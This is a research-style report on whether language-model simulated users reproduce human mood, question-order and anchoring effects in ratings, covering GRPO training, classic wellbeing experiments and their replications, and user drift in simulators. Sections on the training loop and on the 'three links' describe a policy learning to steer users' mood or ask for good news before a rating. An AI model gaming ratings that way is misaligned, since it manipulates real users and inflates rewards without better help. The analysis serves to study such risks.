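# Whether language-model simulated users reproduce human mood and context effects on ratings

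## Simulated users as raters, and the question they raise

A simulated user is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. It writes the user's messages, rates the assistant's replies, or does both. Developers use simulated users to test conversational assistants and, increasingly, to train them, so simulated users' ratings can shape how an assistant talks to people. Human ratings shift with things that have little to do with what people are rating, such as their mood, the previous question, or a number somebody just mentioned. It is an open question whether simulated users' ratings shift in the same way and, if they do, what an assistant learns from them.

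Simulated users come in two main kinds. A role-playing simulator is a general chat model prompted to act as a user. A fine-tuned simulator is a model trained further on real users' messages or ratings. The messages often come from WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations between people and ChatGPT.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The assistant being trained is called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing a reply given the conversation so far. The policy holds a conversation, which receives a numerical rating at the end. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make replies from highly rated conversations more likely, and the process repeats with the adjusted policy.

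Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built a typical version in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. A language model first summarised what the user wanted in each of many WildChat conversations, such as a shorter version of a text. This summary, called the intent, was included only in the simulated user's prompt and not in the policy's, since real users seldom state their whole aim at the start. The two models then exchanged messages for at most five rounds, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations. Two more language models, the judges, each scored the finished conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores.

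For the adjustment, Suh and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm common in this field. It runs several conversations from the same starting point and compares each with the rest. If conversation *i* earned reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its advantage is

*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*r<sub>i</sub>* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and the algorithm makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. Take four conversations with rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7, so the replies in the last conversation gain and those in the first lose.

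Suppose the simulated user starts all four conversations in a good mood, and this raises every rating by one point. The mean also rises by one point, so subtracting it leaves the advantages unchanged (unless some ratings hit the top of the scale). A shift in ratings therefore affects training only if it differs between conversations in the group. Apart from chance variation in the simulated user's messages, the conversations differ only because of the policy's own behaviour. If the policy happens to steer one conversation towards a pleasant subject just before the rating, this could raise that conversation's advantage, and the algorithm would reinforce the steering.

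### Writing turns and giving ratings

A simulated user can do two jobs in this loop. It can write the user's turns, which determine the situations the policy meets in training, and it can give ratings, which determine which behaviour is rewarded. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction before comparing simulators with 451 people. Mood and context can affect either job. A prompt that describes an irritable user may produce curt messages, which a separate judge then reads and scores, or it may directly lower the score the simulated user gives. When a separate judge gives the score, any context effect in it comes partly from the judge.

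Most training systems use a separate judge. One reason is that a fine-tuned simulator usually learns only to predict the next user message, and its output has no place for a score. A judge can also receive information that helps it score. In Suh and colleagues' system, the judges' prompt includes the user's intent so that they can assess whether the assistant met the underlying goal. Developers can also validate a separate judge on its own. In *SimulatorArena*, a benchmark for comparing simulated users with real ones, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested five language models as raters, checking how well they agreed with human ratings and whether they favoured their own replies.

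Other systems take the reward from the simulated user, an idea older than today's chat models. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) describes a simulated user that rewarded a database-search assistant by a fixed rule. The assistant received 2 points if the item the user wanted came first in its list of results, 0.4 if it came fifth and −1 if the search failed. It also lost 0.1 points for every turn. Mood can have almost no effect on such a reward, because a cheerful conversation and a tense one get the same score if they are the same length and end in the same list.

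Later developers gave simulated users something like emotions. *EmoUS* (2023) presents a simulated user that generates an emotion with each message in tasks such as booking a hotel. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a progression from cooperative simulated users to vague, emotional and persona-driven ones, with more elaborate reward design at each stage. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses the simulated user's final emotion score as the reward.

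Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, make the fullest case for letting the simulated user do the rating. Their fine-tuned simulator writes a short evaluation before each new user message: a first-person thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a reaction. In symbols, with *c* for the conversation so far, *z* for the evaluation and *u* for the next message,

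P(*z*, *u* | *c*) = P(*z* | *c*) × P(*u* | *z*, *c*).

The evaluation depends on the whole conversation, and the next message depends on both. The policy's reward is the average rating across turns.

Naous and colleagues give two reasons for this design. An outside judge's ratings may poorly match the user's own view of the exchange, and every call to a judge uses computation. Dropping the judge cut the computation for a training run by more than half. The resulting assistants satisfied 41.4% of checklist items on a benchmark of real users' tasks, compared with 41.1% for assistants trained with the same simulator and a judge. This gap is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Another language model checked the items, so the comparison does not show that people would find the assistants equally good.

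Real people wrote the messages in the training data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, produced the ratings by inferring from each conversation what the user would have thought. If real users' moods affected their private opinions of ChatGPT, the simulator could learn that effect only to the extent that Gemini could infer it from the text.

Developers can also use a simulated user's reactions in training without using them as the score. *MIMESIS* (2026) bases the reward on task success and turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies.

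### Why developers simulate

The obvious reason to simulate users is to save money. Dou and colleagues paid 107 online workers 20 dollars an hour to hold and rate 909 conversations, each of which took more than 20 minutes. The total was about 10,000 dollars, or 11 dollars per conversation. They put the cost of simulation at under 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Naous and colleagues drew 100,000 conversations from WildChat as starting points for reinforcement learning. At 11 dollars each, one human conversation per starting point would cost about 1.1 million dollars, and GRPO needs several per starting point.

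Human ratings also go out of date during training, because each adjustment produces a slightly different policy whose conversations nobody has rated yet. A simulated user is available at every step. Suh and colleagues add that simulation is safer because it spares people from talking to a half-trained model. Evaluations with people are also hard to repeat, since the pool of participants changes from one round to the next.

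People also disagree a good deal about the same assistant. Dou and colleagues found 34 pairs of workers who had brought the same maths problem to the same assistant. The two workers' ratings differed in 85% of the pairs, and by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 56%. Much of this must come from differences in skill and in how the conversations went. Some may come from mood, but the researchers did not record it. A developer who wants simulated ratings to resemble human ones has to decide which parts of this variation to copy.

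### Why mood and context matter for these ratings

A user's mood doesn't affect a reward that records whether a piece of code runs, but it can affect a reward for satisfaction, because the main evidence of satisfaction is what the user reports. The same is true of wellbeing, and there is pressure to train for it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that providers should offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term wellbeing, since training on momentary approval rewards flattery and easy agreement. They would measure delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals, partly with established psychological questionnaires. The reward would then cover a longer period, but much of it would still depend on what users report about themselves.

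Survey statisticians have long known how easily such answers can be swayed. The OECD's (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective wellbeing tell statistics offices to put wellbeing questions near the start of a survey, and never straight after questions likely to stir strong emotion, such as those about income, unemployment or being the victim of a crime. A rating at the end of a conversation cannot follow this advice, because it comes after whatever the user wanted to talk about, which may well have been losing a job. The OECD also rejects proxy answers, in which one member of a household reports on another's wellbeing. Although the guidelines concern household surveys, not chatbots, a simulated user's wellbeing rating is a much more remote kind of proxy answer.

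These worries are all about context effects, which are changes in a rating caused by something other than what the person is rating. For example, a user might give a recipe 8 out of 10 after a joke when they would have given it 7 without the joke.

Incidental mood is a feeling whose cause is unrelated to the thing being judged, as when a user rates the assistant's tax advice higher because their football team has just won. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with integral affect, the feeling that the thing itself produces, such as annoyance at tax advice that turned out to be wrong. The paper reviews an account in which people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and mistake their existing mood for the answer. It cites experiments in which finding a coin in a copying machine, or a favourite team's victory, changed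 how people rated their wellbeing. The effect tended to vanish when experimenters reminded participants where the mood came from. Reproducing this pattern is a demanding test for a simulated user, because its mood usually exists only as words in a prompt, and the prompt often states the cause too.

Whether mood is incidental or integral to a rating depends on what the rating is for. If an assistant cheers up a user who is anxious about a landlord, the user's better mood is incidental to a rating of the assistant's tax advice, but it is what a rating of emotional support should measure.

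A question-order effect is a context effect in which the answer to one question depends on which question came before it. For example, a user reports lower life satisfaction when the assistant asks about their job search first. Priming is a change in judgement that follows exposure to a related word, idea or image, as when a user is more forgiving of a clumsy reply after chatting about a kind neighbour. Anchoring is a shift in a numerical judgement towards a number seen earlier. A user who has just mentioned a film that scored 9 might give the assistant 8 instead of 7. These categories overlap. The job-search question might lower the later answer by priming thoughts of failure, by worsening the user's mood, or both.

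Researchers usually compare the size of such effects with the standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If users give an average rating of 7.4 after a compliment and 7.0 without one, and the standard deviation is 2 points, *d* is 0.2. Comparing *d* between people and simulated users can mislead when their ratings differ in spread. If simulated ratings also rise from 7.0 to 7.4 but have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, *d* is 0.8, four times the human figure for the same shift. A fair comparison therefore requires the raw shift and the standard deviation as well as *d*.

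### Three links

The report's main question has three parts. Do simulated users' ratings show mood and context effects at all? If so, do the effects match those in people in size and direction? And does a policy trained on these ratings learn something from the effects that also works on people?

Training a policy on simulated ratings can have drawbacks whether the simulated users' mood effect is absent, too large or realistic. If they show no mood effect, the policy gets no reward for playing on mood, but the simulated ratings will miss real variation in human ones. If the effect is much larger than in people, the policy may learn an exploit, meaning a behaviour that raises the rating without improving what the rating is meant to measure. With real users, the exploit may do little except waste their time. A close match is in one respect the worst case. A policy that learned to ask users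 for good news just before requesting a rating would affect real ratings about as much as simulated ones. Developers generally want simulators to be realistic, but here greater realism would make the trick more effective on real users.

The evidence covers each link separately. Experiments that give language models survey questions can show whether an effect exists, and comparing the results with human answers to the same questions can show whether it is the right size, but most of these experiments don't train an assistant. Training studies seldom manipulate mood or question order. Suh and colleagues come closest to testing the last link. They tried their trained assistants on 283 people, but measured which assistant people preferred, not whether any assistant had learned to influence their mood. No known study has induced a mood in simulated users, trained a policy on the resulting ratings,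 and measured the policy's effect on people, so any claim about the full chain is inferred from evidence about its parts.

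## How large mood and context effects are in people's ratings

To judge whether simulated users reproduce human mood and context effects, a developer needs to know how large those effects are in people. Psychologists have mostly measured them on questions about life satisfaction, such as "How satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?", and rarely on ratings of chatbots. The best-known experiments, from the 1980s and early 1990s, reported very large effects. Later tests with far bigger samples mostly found small ones, so a benchmark based on those early experiments would probably be much too high.

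### The original mood experiments

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) reports two experiments. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat one at a time in a soundproofed room, supposedly for a study of memory for sounds. The experimenters told some students that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing about its effects. During a 25-minute wait, the students described a happy or a sad event from their own lives in detail, a task meant to induce a mood, and then rated their life satisfaction.

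Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower, but much less so if they thought the room was depressing, because they could blame the room for how they felt. Those who felt sad in a room they thought should cheer them up rated their lives even lower. Beliefs about the room made no clear difference to the ratings of students in a happy mood.

Schwarz and Clore (2003) recall in *Mood as Information* that, for the second experiment, callers phoned students either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or several days into a rainy spell. The callers pretended to be phoning from out of town. Some went straight to the life-satisfaction questions, some first asked in passing what the weather was like, and some explained that the study was about weather and mood.

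When nobody mentioned the weather, the average rating was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy days, according to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the standard deviation at about 1.69, so

*d* = (6.57 − 4.86) / 1.69 ≈ 1.0.

That is a very large effect. Simonsohn points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse in the past year differ by only about 1.5 points on the same scale. The estimate is also very imprecise. The study split just 84 people across two kinds of weather and three kinds of call, or about 14 per group, so the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.8.

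When the caller did mention the weather, people on rainy days were as satisfied as people on sunny ones. Psychologists call this discounting, because people discount a mood once they notice its cause.

### Why mood would change a rating

A good mood may raise ratings by bringing good memories to mind. Schwarz and Clore preferred the explanation they call mood as information, in which people mistake their current mood for the answer. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, cite a survey in which Canadian adults explained how they had arrived at their wellbeing ratings, and 41 to 53% of the reasons they gave referred to how they felt at that moment.

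The discounting result helps separate the two explanations. Students in the first experiment had just spent a long time on a sad memory, which a remark about the room could not remove from their minds. If memories alone lowered the ratings, the remark should have made no difference. In the telephone experiment, the callers also asked about current mood at the end. On rainy days, mentioning the weather had stopped people from using their mood to judge their lives, but had not improved the mood itself.

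The theory does not predict that a better mood raises every rating. In an experiment that Västfjäll and colleagues review, people in a pleasant room rated their lives higher, but their own housing lower, than people in an unpleasant room did. The pleasant room probably served as a standard of comparison that made their student dormitories look poor. Schwarz and Clore discuss another case, in which people judge how well a story succeeded in making them sad, and those in a cheerful mood conclude that it failed. A simulated user that added a point to every rating whenever its prompt described a good mood would raise the housing and story ratings where people would lower them.

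Specific emotions also affect judgements differently from moods. An angry person usually knows what the anger is about, and is therefore less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger affects unrelated judgements most after it has faded into a general irritability with no obvious cause. On this account, a user who is furious about a parking fine might rate the assistant more fairly than one who is mildly irritable without knowing why.

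### The original question-order experiments

Another group of classic experiments changed the order of two questions. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked students how satisfied they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. Schwarz and Strack report that the correlation between the answers was −0.12 when the life-satisfaction question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, did the same with marital satisfaction, and the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.67 when the marital question came first.

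A change in correlation cannot be converted to *d*, because the correlation can change while the average rating stays the same. Suppose two people would each rate their lives 7. After a question about dating, the one with a busy love life says 8 and the lonely one says 6. The average is still 7, but the ratings now correlate with their love lives. A developer who compared only average ratings would miss this effect in both people and simulated users.

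The usual measure for such cases is Cohen's *q*, the difference between two correlations after a transformation that spreads out the high values:

*q* = *z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>, where *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

By convention 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The dating experiment gives a *q* of 0.91 and the marriage experiment 0.48.

Schwarz and Strack attribute the rise to accessibility, meaning how easily a fact comes to mind. People stop searching their memory once they have enough for an answer, and they think first of whatever they have just been talking about. The effect should therefore weaken when other facts are also easy to recall. Schwarz and colleagues tested this by asking about work and leisure as well as marriage before the general question, and the correlation rose only to 0.46, a *q* of 0.17. Schwarz and Strack also expect little effect on someone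 going through a divorce, who would think of the marriage anyway.

People do not always use easily recalled facts in their answers. In conversation, they normally avoid repeating what the listener already knows, so someone who has just described their marriage may take a question about life in general to mean life apart from the marriage. The researchers encouraged this reading by announcing that they would ask two questions about wellbeing. With the announcement, the correlation between the two answers was only 0.15 for dating and 0.18 for marriage, even though the specific question still came first. When they explicitly asked people to leave the marriage aside, the correlation was a similar 0.20.

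The same norm can change average ratings. Strack and two colleagues asked people to rate their happiness and their satisfaction with life. When the questions came from two different researchers, in separate questionnaires, happiness averaged 8.0 and satisfaction 8.2, and the answers correlated at 0.96. When one researcher asked both in a row, happiness averaged 8.2 and satisfaction 7.4, and the correlation fell to 0.75. Apparently people assumed that nobody would ask the same thing twice, so they looked for a difference between the questions.

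A chat with an assistant is a single conversation, so this norm should matter more there than in a questionnaire. A user who has spent ten minutes discussing a failing marriage might leave it out of their answer when the assistant then asks about their life in general. This is an inference, because these experiments used survey questions and human researchers.

Recalling happy or sad events can raise or lower people's ratings of their wellbeing, depending on how long ago the events happened. In a 1985 experiment, people who had listed three happy recent events rated their wellbeing at 8.9 on an 11-point scale, against 7.1 for people who had listed three sad ones. When the events were at least five years old, the order reversed, with ratings of 7.5 after happy events and 8.5 after sad ones. People seem to treat recent events as part of their present life and use distant ones as a standard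 to compare it with.

### How the weather effect fared in larger samples

Feddersen and colleagues repeated the weather comparison on a much larger scale, matching 96,472 interviews from an Australian household survey with records from nearby weather stations. Because the survey covers the same people every year, the researchers could compare each person's answers on brighter and duller days.

Life satisfaction was very slightly higher on sunnier days. One standard deviation more sunshine added 0.012 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.52, so *d* was about 0.008. Even the difference between the darkest and brightest days in the data comes to only 0.07 points, about a twenty-fifth of the difference reported in 1983. Having another person in the room during the interview added 0.04 points, about as much as a large change in the weather.

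Lucas and Lawless (2013) found little evidence of a relation between weather and life satisfaction among roughly a million Americans. They found no larger effects on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season, or different from the days just before.

Simonsohn considers three ways the design of the newer studies might have hidden a real effect, and his rebuttals are persuasive as far as the weather is concerned. First, the 1983 callers picked days that should have moved people's moods, while the surveys used whatever weather there was. But the 1983 gap came from low ratings on the rainy days, which were much like the days before them. Second, survey respondents had already answered many other questions, and their mood might have affected those answers instead. But the students had also been making judgements all day before they were called. Third, a national sample might give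 noisier answers than a group of students, but the Australian ratings varied slightly less than the students' did.

Some researchers still find that weather affects life satisfaction. In *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*, Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad report a statistically significant effect in two large Canadian health surveys, stronger in women and in people with poor health. *How weather conditions affect well-being*, a review, cites a German study with a similar result. With samples this large, however, a statistically significant effect can be far too small to see in an individual rating.

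Weather may also affect individuals strongly but in different ways, as Yarkoni (2015) suggests in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*. One person might hate cold winters and another hot summers, and the two effects would cancel out in the average. If so, simulated users should differ in how they react to weather, even if their average hardly moves.

These findings don't refute the theory of mood as information. Schwarz objected to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and the large surveys did not measure mood. If the weather barely changes how people feel, it can't change their ratings much either. The Australian data even weakly support the theory. The weather had almost no effect on answers to nine more specific questions, on topics such as health, home and job, which people can presumably answer without consulting their mood. Its effect on life satisfaction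 also declined as people gained experience with the survey.

### Direct tests of mood

A better test is to change people's moods directly. Yap and colleagues (2017) did this in nine experiments, some of them close replications of the classic studies. The effects on life satisfaction were mostly small and inconsistent, and well below what the classic studies had suggested.

*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* looks for mood effects beyond life satisfaction. The experiment put most participants into a good or a bad mood, then asked about working conditions, health and personality. The answers changed little or not at all, and a second experiment gave the same result. Possible exceptions included job satisfaction, support from co-workers and agreeableness, though with so many questions some of these may be chance findings. These exceptions are relevant because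 a rating of an assistant is also an attitude towards something the rater has just dealt with socially, so it resembles these questions more than it resembles a question about working hours.

The evidence for discounting is weaker than its fame suggests. The 1983 results come from groups of about 10 to 14 people, and surveys that never draw attention to the weather cannot test for discounting. If ordinary moods shift ratings only slightly, discounting has little to remove, and testing for it would take thousands of participants. Requiring simulated users to show discounting is therefore risky. A simulated user whose rating falls in a bad mood and recovers once the prompt names the cause would reproduce the classic finding, but most people may not respond that way.

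### Question order in larger samples

Question-order effects have been inconsistent across studies. Schimmack and Oishi (2005) pooled the existing experiments, added several of their own, and concluded that order usually makes only a small difference to these correlations. Many Labs 2, a large international replication project, did not find the rise in the marriage correlation. When people rate their lives more than once in the same interview, the questions in between also have only small effects on the last rating.

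In *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, published on his blog Replication Index, Schimmack accuses Schwarz and Strack of citing selectively and hiding contrary evidence. The underlying disagreement is about how stable these ratings are. Schwarz and Strack argued that people make up an answer on the spot, and noted that when the same question was asked twice within an hour, the answers correlated at no more than 0.60. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, a handbook chapter, argues instead that ratings are fairly stable over time and that theories based on priming cannot explain why. The Australian survey supports the chapter's view. Differences between people accounted for about 60% of the variation in life satisfaction over nine years, although some of that is noise, because a model with a separate term for every person always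 fits some.

One question-order effect has been found in a very large sample. Gallup asks Americans to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and for a time it asked a random part of its sample political questions just before the ladder. Those respondents placed themselves more than half a rung lower on average than the others (Deaton and Stone, 2016). The standard deviation is about two rungs, so *d* is around 0.3.

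A plausible reason this effect persisted when the others shrank is that politics annoys many people and so lowers their ratings, whereas a question about marriage raises some ratings and lowers others. Most people also think about their marriage without being asked, so the question adds little. The political questions probably brought up something that many respondents would otherwise have left out.

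| Effect | Original size | Later size | Samples (original; later) | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy or sunny day on life satisfaction | 1.71 points, *d* ≈ 1.0 | 0.012 points, *d* ≈ 0.008, per standard deviation of sunshine (Feddersen and colleagues); little or none (Lucas and Lawless) | 84 students; 96,472 interviews and about a million people | Far smaller; existence disputed |
| Induced mood on life satisfaction | Lower after a sad memory; no *d* available | Mostly small and inconsistent (Yap and colleagues) | 61 students; nine experiments | Shrank |
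| Dating question first | Correlation from −0.12 to 0.66, *q* = 0.91 | Order effects small on average (Schimmack and Oishi) | Students; pooled experiments | Shrank |
| Marriage question first | Correlation from 0.32 to 0.67, *q* = 0.48 | No rise (Many Labs 2) | One survey experiment; international replication | Did not replicate |
| Political questions first | More than half a rung, *d* ≈ 0.3 | No separate retest | Gallup's survey of Americans | Survives |

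These results suggest that a simulated user's ratings should shift by close to zero in response to minor everyday influences such as the weather, and by perhaps 0.3 when an upsetting subject comes immediately before the rating. A simulator that reproduced the full 1983 weather effect would overstate the effect of weather on people's ratings.

### Ratings of conversations

Studies of people rating chatbots seldom manipulate mood, but they offer evidence on a related context effect called recency, in which people give extra weight to what happened last. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) had online workers chat with one of four chatbots for six turns each. After every reply, the workers marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar questions. Each chatbot received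 about 68 final ratings per question.

The researchers then estimated how much each reply counted towards the final rating. In a simplified form,

final rating = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>6</sub>*x*<sub>6</sub>,

where *x*<sub>1</sub> is the worker's mark for the first reply, *x*<sub>6</sub> the mark for the last, and each *b* the weight of that reply. If people simply averaged their impressions, the six weights would be about equal. In fact the later replies tended to have larger ones.

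Smith and colleagues call this a possible recency bias, but it could have other explanations. The first replies in a chat are often greetings, which tell the worker little about the chatbot. By the sixth turn, workers may also have formed an overall opinion that affects both their rating of that reply and their final rating. Smith and colleagues did not put the same good or bad reply early in some conversations and late in others, which would have been a firmer test. Recency bias is still plausible, because earlier psychological research found it strongest when people judge immediately, as chat users usually do.

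Ratings also varied so much from day to day that the researchers tested all four chatbots at the same time to keep the comparison fair. They suspected this was because different workers were available on different days. Mood may also have contributed, but they did not measure it.

In the same data, a small context effect could be about as large as the difference between two chatbots of very different sizes. The standard deviation of the final ratings was between 0.8 and 1.3 points, so an effect with a *d* of 0.2 would move a rating by about 0.2 points. When workers rated how much they would like to have a long conversation with each chatbot, a model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 4.19 and a model one-thirtieth its size scored 3.97, a difference of 0.22.

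## How a simulated user produces a rating

A language model generates a simulated user's rating from a prompt. Simulated users differ only in their prompts, so mood or context can affect a rating only by changing the prompt's text, which in turn changes the probabilities of the possible answers. This effect is hard to measure because a sentence about a bad mood can change the kind of person the model simulates as well as how that person feels. Simulated ratings also tend to be higher and less varied than human ones, which distorts comparisons of effect size.

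### From prompt to number

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompts for a simulated user who asks a recommendation assistant for a book. The prompt starts with a persona, here just an age and a gender, and the goal of finding a book to read. The conversation transcript follows, with the roles swapped. Developers train chat models to write the assistant's turns, so the software presents the recommender's messages as user messages, and the model writes the simulated user's replies in the assistant's place. The prompt ends with a question about how likely the user is to read the book, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

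Other studies use much longer personas and no conversation. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave models about 40 of a real person's survey answers and asked for that person's life satisfaction as a whole number from 1 to 10.

The model responds to the question with a score for every token, or piece of text, that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the score for answer *k*, then

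*p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>k</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* / *T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are, and at lower temperatures the likeliest answers become likelier still.

A developer can turn these probabilities into a rating by drawing one answer at random, taking the most likely answer, or averaging. The choice affects how large a context effect looks. In an invented example, a model gives probabilities of 20%, 38% and 42% to ratings of 6, 7 and 8. After the user mentions a delayed train, the probabilities become 25%, 40% and 35%. The average rating falls by 0.12, from 7.22 to 7.10, while the most likely answer falls by a full point, from 8 to 7. If the model had slightly preferred 7 at first, the most likely answer would not have changed.

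Random draws give the right shift on average, but they are very noisy. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) averaged 50 draws for each question. In the train example the draws have a standard deviation of about 0.76, so an average of 50 has a standard error of about 0.11, nearly as large as the effect. Calculating the average from the probabilities avoids this noise, but not every commercial model provides them.

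Sampling settings can also remove unusual answers. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.7 and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. With these settings, if the model gave a rating of 2 a 3% chance, that rating would normally never appear, even though a few real users might well give it.

### Where mood and context can enter

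The most direct way to give a simulated user a mood is to write it into the persona, for example by adding that the user has had a bad day. Mood can also enter through the transcript, when the user mentions something sad or the assistant compliments the user. Earlier questions and ratings affect the answer if the developer leaves them in the prompt. The wording of the rating question and the labels on the scale can also shift the probability of each rating.

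Some common designs prevent simulated users from showing question-order effects, because the model never sees an earlier question. Lin and colleagues asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could affect another. Gui and Toubia's human participants answered questions about 40 products in a row, but the model received each question in a fresh prompt.

A mood or temperament described in the prompt may not show in the simulated user's messages. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model playing a customer, to vary its tone, push back and show frustration when the assistant made mistakes. Across 50 tasks, the share of its messages containing emotional words fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. The share containing polite words fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human share of 11% but still above it. The researchers measured emotion by matching words, which misses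 frustration expressed only through curtness.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests one way irrelevant text could affect a rating. The researchers gave four models fabricated research papers linking one made-up experience, such as listening to unicorn voices, to high life satisfaction and another, such as having a dinosaur companion, to low. They then asked the models to predict satisfaction for five new descriptions whose wording fell between the two. In three of the models, predicted satisfaction changed gradually as the wording shifted from one experience toward the other, and the trend reversed when the papers swapped the two experiences. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only a weak trend. If current models behave similarly, a remark about a delayed train could lower a rating partly because its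 words resemble those in other texts about dissatisfied people, which would be a different process from mood as information.

### User drift

A persona leaves out nearly everything about a person, and the model fills the gaps from whatever else is in the prompt. Lin and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches, one who discusses exercise in technical terms and one who discusses it in general terms. To keep the conversation coherent, the model may simulate a serious athlete with the first coach and a less active man with the second, even though the persona is the same. If the second man reports higher satisfaction, his coach may have been more helpful, or he may be easier to please. This unintended change in who is being simulated is called user drift.

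In an experiment with people, the participants exist before the experimenter assigns them to a condition, and the assignment cannot change who they were. Let *L* stand for what the persona states, *X* for all of the user's characteristics, *A* for the condition and *Y* for the rating. A randomised experiment measures the average rating in condition *a* over a fixed population:

E[*Y*(*a*) | *L*] = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*, *L*] × P(*X* = *x* | *L*).

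The simulator gives

E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *L*] = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> E[*Y* | *A* = *a*, *X* = *x*, *L*] × P(*X* = *x* | *A* = *a*, *L*).

The experiment and the simulator differ only in the last term. The experiment weights each kind of user by P(*X* | *L*), which is the same in every condition, while the simulator uses P(*X* | *A*, *L*), which can change with the condition. Running the same persona through both conditions does not prevent this, because any such change happens after the model has processed the condition.

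Models learn these associations from text about ordinary life, where nobody assigns conditions at random. People who get technical exercise advice are more athletic on average, and people in a bad mood today are more likely to be unhappy in general. A simulator that reflects this is therefore a reasonable guide to how users who happen to be in a bad mood rate an assistant, but a poor one to how putting users in a bad mood would change their ratings, which is what the experiments on people measured.

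An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose some users are habitually unhappy and rate an assistant 4, while the others rate it 7. A passing bad mood truly lowers everyone's rating by 0.2. With a neutral prompt, 30% of the simulated users are of the unhappy kind, so the average rating is

0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 7 = 6.1.

The bad-mood prompt raises the unhappy share to 60%, and the average becomes

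0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 − 0.2 = 5.0.

The apparent effect of mood is −1.1. With the share held at 30%, the average would have been 5.9 and the effect −0.2. The remaining −0.9 comes from simulating different people. A developer who saw only the two averages might conclude that the model had reproduced something like the large effects in early mood studies, even though mood itself had little effect.

Lin and colleagues derive the general relation,

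observed effect = true effect + average drift,

where the drift term is the difference in ratings due only to the change in population, averaged over the two conditions. It can have either sign. If a prompt about a failed exam led the model to simulate more students, and students tended to rate assistants generously, drift would hide part of the mood effect or even reverse it.

### Testing for drift

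Nobody can observe all the characteristics of a simulated user, so Lin and colleagues test for drift indirectly, with negative controls. These are questions about traits the condition should not affect, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between conditions, the simulated population has probably changed.

They measure the difference with the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ<sub>*z*</sub> |P(*Z* = *z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − P(*Z* = *z* | *A* = 0, *L*)|,

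where *Z* is the answer to the control question. A distance of 0 means identical answers and 1 means no overlap. If 40% of simulated users say they have heard of a book after one conversation and 70% after another, the distance is 0.3.

The tests covered three settings. In the first, simulated survey respondents read a statement that either supported or opposed making border security a priority, then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be for the government. In the other two, simulated users discussed a book or a film with a recommender instructed to be positive or negative about that title. Six models simulated the users: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the tests used 100 personas with 30 trials each.

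Before any correction, the control answers differed substantially between conditions across models and settings. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but the small Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. With books and films, drift varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-4B drifted very little in the film conversations.

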